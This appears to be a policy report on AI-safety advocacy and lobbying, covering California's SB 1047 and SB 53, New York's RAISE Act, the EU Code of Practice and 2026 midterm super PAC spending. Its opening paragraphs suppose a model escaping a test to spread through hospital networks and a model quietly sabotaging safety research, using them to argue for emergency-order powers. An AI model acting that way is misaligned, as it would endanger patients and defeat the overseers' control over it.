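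If a model broke out of a test and began spreading through hospital networks, the bill's exclusion for testing could give the developer an argument against the order. The redraft would remove that exclusion once a model affects outside systems, and would let the Secretary act before anyone died. The order would take effect immediately, as it would under the bill, and CAISI would have three days to study the evidence. If the developer needed two months to fix the flaw, the government would have to persuade a judge to extend the order.

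The redraft has its own drawbacks. CAISI could be too cautious, or its director could give in to pressure from the White House. A judge might accept the government's national security claims without much scrutiny, or lift an order too soon because the technical evidence was hard to follow. The harm threshold would also exclude slower dangers, such as a model that quietly sabotages safety research, so ordinary audits and reporting duties would have to catch them.

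## How outside groups change AI laws

To change an AI law, an outside group has to persuade a legislator, governor, agency, standards committee or judge, and each of them can act only at certain points.

| Point | Who can take part | What tends to move officials |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | People the author invites | Ready-made wording |
| Committee amendment | Anyone can write; some can testify | Specific changes from a group whose support the author wants |
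| Signature | People with access to the governor | A text that another state has already passed |
| Agency comments | Anyone | Data, and objections that could later persuade a court |
| Technical standards | Experts chosen by national standards bodies | Draft text and regular attendance |
| Court briefs | Groups with a lawyer, often with the court's permission | Facts or legal history that the parties left out |
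| Enforcement complaints | Usually anyone | Documented violations |

American agencies have to answer significant comments on a proposed rule, and a court can set the rule aside if they don't. One detailed objection can therefore matter more than thousands of identical emails.

Standards committees get less attention, although official European standards carry legal weight under the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in 2025 that more than half the members of the main European AI standards committee came from companies or consultancies. Few small charities can afford to send an expert to years of meetings.

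After a law has passed, outside groups can still change what it means in practice by filing court briefs and complaints. According to Broadband Breakfast, the Supreme Court cited a brief by the privacy group EPIC when it protected mobile phones from warrantless searches. The justices were unanimous, so the brief may not have changed the result. EPIC and other groups also complained to the Federal Trade Commission about Facebook in 2009, and the agency issued an order against the company in 2012.

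Industry lobbying against a bill can also fail at the committee and veto stages. CCIA, a technology trade association, opposed a broad AI bill in Connecticut at a committee hearing in March 2026 and asked for a veto in May, but the governor signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast.

### California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 with the support of several advocacy groups, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. In July, Anthropic asked for changes in a letter, and in August an Assembly committee adopted several of them. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that they had done so. The committee also removed a planned state agency for frontier models and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic then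 said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He then asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to lead a group of experts. They published a draft in March 2025, took comments, and finished *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June. It supported transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside assessment, but did not endorse any bill.

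Wiener's next bill, SB 53, initially dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July 2025 he added duties based on the report, and in September the legislature weakened some of them.

| Issue | Earlier wording or rule | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | SB 1047: no release if there is "an unreasonable risk" of critical harm | Publish a safety framework and comply with it |
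| Stolen weights | SB 53 in July: report any unauthorized access | Report only access "that results in death or bodily injury" |
| Audits | SB 1047: yearly from 2026; SB 53 in July: yearly from 2030 | None |

The San Francisco Public Press reports that the late amendments also cut fines and narrowed the whistleblower protections after technology lobbyists complained about earlier versions. Wiener did not respond to its request for records of his contacts with the industry, and legislative officials declined to release them. The timing suggests that lobbying influenced the amendments, but outsiders cannot tell who asked for which change.

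The experts' influence is easier to trace. Their report gave Newsom a way to sign a frontier AI law a year after he had vetoed one, and the main duties in SB 53 follow its recommendations. But the audit requirement was dropped even though the report supported outside assessment. The experts seem to have shaped the type of law that passed, but how strict it was depended on the final bargaining.

### New York: a bill rewritten at signature

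New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to act on it. New York governors can sign a bill on the condition that legislators later pass agreed changes, called "chapter amendments." According to MultiState, these can range from technical adjustments to much larger changes.

In December, Hochul replaced the bill's text with language almost identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, then won back some provisions, as City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes.

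| Issue | Passed in June | Hochul's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models | No release if there is an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | No ban | No ban |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with high computing costs | Developers with high revenue | Developers with high revenue |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| When the deadline applies | Also on reasonable belief | Only once an incident has definitely happened | Also on reasonable belief |
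| Safety plan | Protections that would reduce the risk | How the developer will "approach" risks | How it will "handle" them, in detail |

The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. The final law also narrowed an important reporting duty. The June bill required developers to report a theft of model weights if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The final law requires them to report a theft only if someone dies or is injured. The original duty applied before anyone was hurt, but it was not quite unconditional, contrary to the San Francisco Public Press's description.

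Hochul's official reason, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That is a fair criticism of a phrase such as "unreasonable risk", but it does not explain the 90 per cent cut in fines.

Lobbying plausibly explains the rest. A group supported by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz spent more than $100,000 on digital advertisements and sent New Yorkers text messages against the bill. The American Prospect reports that technology interests held fundraisers for Hochul while she was considering it. But Bores had co-hosted a fundraiser that raised nearly $250,000 for Hochul's campaign, so supporters of the bill had access to her too.

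Public support had little effect. Of 79 letters to legislators, 73 favoured the bill, and a poll found that 84 per cent of New Yorkers did too. Letters help a bill through committee, but by December the sponsors had to choose between Hochul's terms and a possible veto. The state Senate passed the rewritten bill 58–1 in January 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*.

### Who wrote the EU Code of Practice

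The European Commission used a far more open process for its Code of Practice. Nearly 1,000 people joined the first meeting in September 2024, including developers, academics, civil society groups, copyright holders and national officials. Independent experts chaired four working groups and wrote the text. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the group on technical measures to reduce risk. Participants commented on three drafts before the Commission published the final version in July 2025, more than two months late.

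The chairs held separate workshops with model developers, which Corporate Europe Observatory criticised as privileged access. The Commission had reason to listen to developers, because a code that none of them signed would have been of little use. Their ability to refuse to sign gave them bargaining power that the other participants lacked.

Civil rights groups lost one of their main provisions. The second draft, from December 2024, included "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the systemic risks that every signatory must assess. The third draft moved discrimination to a list of optional risks, and the final text leaves it out of the four compulsory risks. Signatories must still consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks, but they have more freedom to conclude that none exist.

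Outside testing remained, with two exceptions, despite developers' objections. Loss of control also stayed on the compulsory list, although some companies considered it speculative.

Industry influence alone doesn't explain these results. The chairs did the drafting, and several of them had published research on severe AI risks. Advocates of safety testing therefore had sympathetic drafters as well as good arguments, while discrimination had fewer advocates among the people writing the risk list.

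### The 2026 midterm elections

After the state campaigns, both sides turned to Congress, mostly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. Leading the Future favours light federal regulation, and its donors include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First supports stricter rules. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, and that the company gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that it did not spend the money on elections.

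| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future won 85 per cent of its races and Public First won 59 per cent, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which was published before two of Leading the Future's races had a result. The comparison is misleading because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Easier races also raised the win rate of Fairshake, a similar group for the cryptocurrency industry. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, according to White (2026) in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*.

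The most expensive AI contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district in June. Bores, the co-author of the RAISE Act, lost to Micah Lasher by about four points. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Bores, while groups that favour AI safety spent more than $19 million for him. Hochul and the retiring congressman endorsed Lasher, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, provided at least $10 million in support. Bores's chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi was 10 per cent when Leading the Future entered the race and 31 per cent on the eve of the vote. The attacks may have helped him by attracting national press coverage.

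Sledge found that by late October, only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. In one late exception, Leading the Future and a closely linked group spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that she lost anyway.

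Federal filings also leave gaps. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis, Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. A watchdog group claims this broke disclosure rules.

Voters were uneasy about AI, but polls differ on how much it affected their votes. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Crowell & Moring cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found AI was the main reason for only 1 per cent of voters. The findings are compatible, because many people can care about an issue without ranking it first.

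On the same day, opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, and a Stanford law professor saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas. This is better evidence than a poll because people voted on the question. But many voters were worried about electricity bills, water and their neighbourhoods, and someone who votes against a data centre doesn't necessarily have an opinion on audits of frontier models.

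Money explains only a small part of these results. The groups chose candidates who were already likely to win, they often spent against each other, and a national swing to the Democrats affected almost every race. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments in 2018 and estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, no effect on which candidates Americans choose in general elections. They found that persuasion was more effective in primaries, where voters cannot rely on party labels. Leading the Future's emphasis on primaries was therefore sensible, although the Bores race shows that outspending an opponent does not guarantee a win there.

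The election may affect AI law more through the people who won. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, will enter the House in January, and both had help from Public First. But donors cannot count on the candidates they support to adopt their positions. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then backed state AI regulations that its funders oppose.

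### Research on lobbying, comments and expert advice

Few studies test whether advocacy has changed AI law, so the best evidence comes from other subjects.

Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee compared almost 1,700 comments with the changes that federal agencies made to about 30 rules between 1994 and 2001. Agencies tended to move towards what business commenters wanted, but not what other commenters wanted. The study could not fully rule out that businesses simply wrote more useful comments. The rules averaged fewer than 60 comments each. A rule on frontier models would get far more attention, so companies might find it harder to shape unnoticed.

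Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington for their 2009 book *Lobbying and Policy Change*. They found only a weak link between a side's resources and its success, partly because wealthy groups often opposed each other. On most issues, policy did not change. Both findings fit federal AI law, where rich companies fund both sides and a group needs only 41 senators to block a bill.

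Donations seem to buy access. In an experiment that Kalla and Broockman published in 2016, a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices for meetings and told a random selection of them that the people attending were donors. Senior officials in those offices were three to four times as likely to attend the meeting. The experiment did not test whether the meetings changed votes. Access may be especially valuable to AI safety groups because the subject is technical and many legislators have no settled view.

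Expert evidence can also change policy. Jonas Hjort and colleagues invited randomly selected Brazilian mayors to a session on research showing that reminder letters increase tax payments. The invitation made their towns about 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. But the letters were cheap and hardly anyone opposed them. A study showing that audits make AI safer would face organised opposition, so it would probably have a smaller effect.

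### How advocacy can go wrong

Advocates who depend on a company's money may start to avoid positions that would hurt it, even if nobody asks them to. Marianne Bertrand and colleagues found in 2021 that soon after American nonprofits received money from a corporate donor, they became more likely to comment on the same regulations as the donor, and their comments resembled the donor's. Anthropic has supported safety laws that many independent experts also wanted, so its funding doesn't show that its allies are wrong. But it spent $200,000 on lobbying over SB 53 before that law lost its audit requirement. Its allies should be able to say publicly whether they would have accepted that change.

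Aggressive campaigns can also strengthen the other side. After Leading the Future attacked Bores, OpenAI employees protested so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, according to NDTV Profit. Safety groups could provoke the same reaction if they look like a front for one developer. Lasher promised in his victory speech not to take his cues from either of the two big AI companies interested in the race.

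Another danger is that AI safety becomes a Democratic cause. Democrats gained in November from attacking technology companies, but they still need Republican votes in the Senate and President Trump's signature to pass a law. Public First has tried to keep the issue bipartisan by supporting Republicans too, although several of them lost, as UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports. State legislators such as Doug Fiefia in Utah may be more useful allies, because they can argue for safety rules without defending the national Democratic Party.

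Advocates may also win a weak law that makes a stronger one harder to pass. An anonymous source in Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* feared that California's law, which "was always meant to be a floor", would become a ceiling. That largely happened in New York. But Illinois then used much of the same text and added a yearly audit, so a weak state law can also be a starting point. A weak federal law that overrides state law is a much greater risk, because it would prevent any state from adding requirements as Illinois did. Advocates can reasonably accept a modest disclosure law in one state, but should be much more careful about giving up state authority in a deal in Congress.

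### Openings after early December 2026

| Date | Opening |
|---|---|
| 7 December 2026 | California's new legislature meets and can begin introducing bills |
| 11 December 2026 | Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, possibly with new limits |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's and Illinois's frontier laws begin to take effect |
| 3 January 2027 | The new Congress begins, and sponsors must reintroduce unfinished bills |
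| 4 January 2027 | California's next governor takes office |
| 6 January 2027 | New York's legislature begins its session |
| 12 January 2027 | Texas's legislature meets for its only regular session until 2029 |
| 12 February 2027 | The White House's Super Intelligence Force is due to complete its first review |
| By mid-2027 | The EU's AI Office is due to review the Code of Practice |

New York may offer the best early opportunity for a small group. Its Department of Financial Services can make rules under the RAISE Act, and state law generally gives the public 60 days to comment on a proposed rule. A group could submit a sample safety framework and show which parts are too vague to count as describing "in detail" how a developer handles a risk. Officials could then copy from the submission into a rule, without asking the legislature to reopen the December 2025 deal.

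California legislators could again propose requiring audits, now that the state is preparing to approve auditors. The new governor was not part of the bargain Newsom made with the industry, but will have to deal with the same companies.

Democrats also won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, according to Lau and colleagues. These officials can investigate deceptive safety claims under existing consumer law. A group that has compared a developer's promises with its conduct can send them a complaint as soon as they take office.
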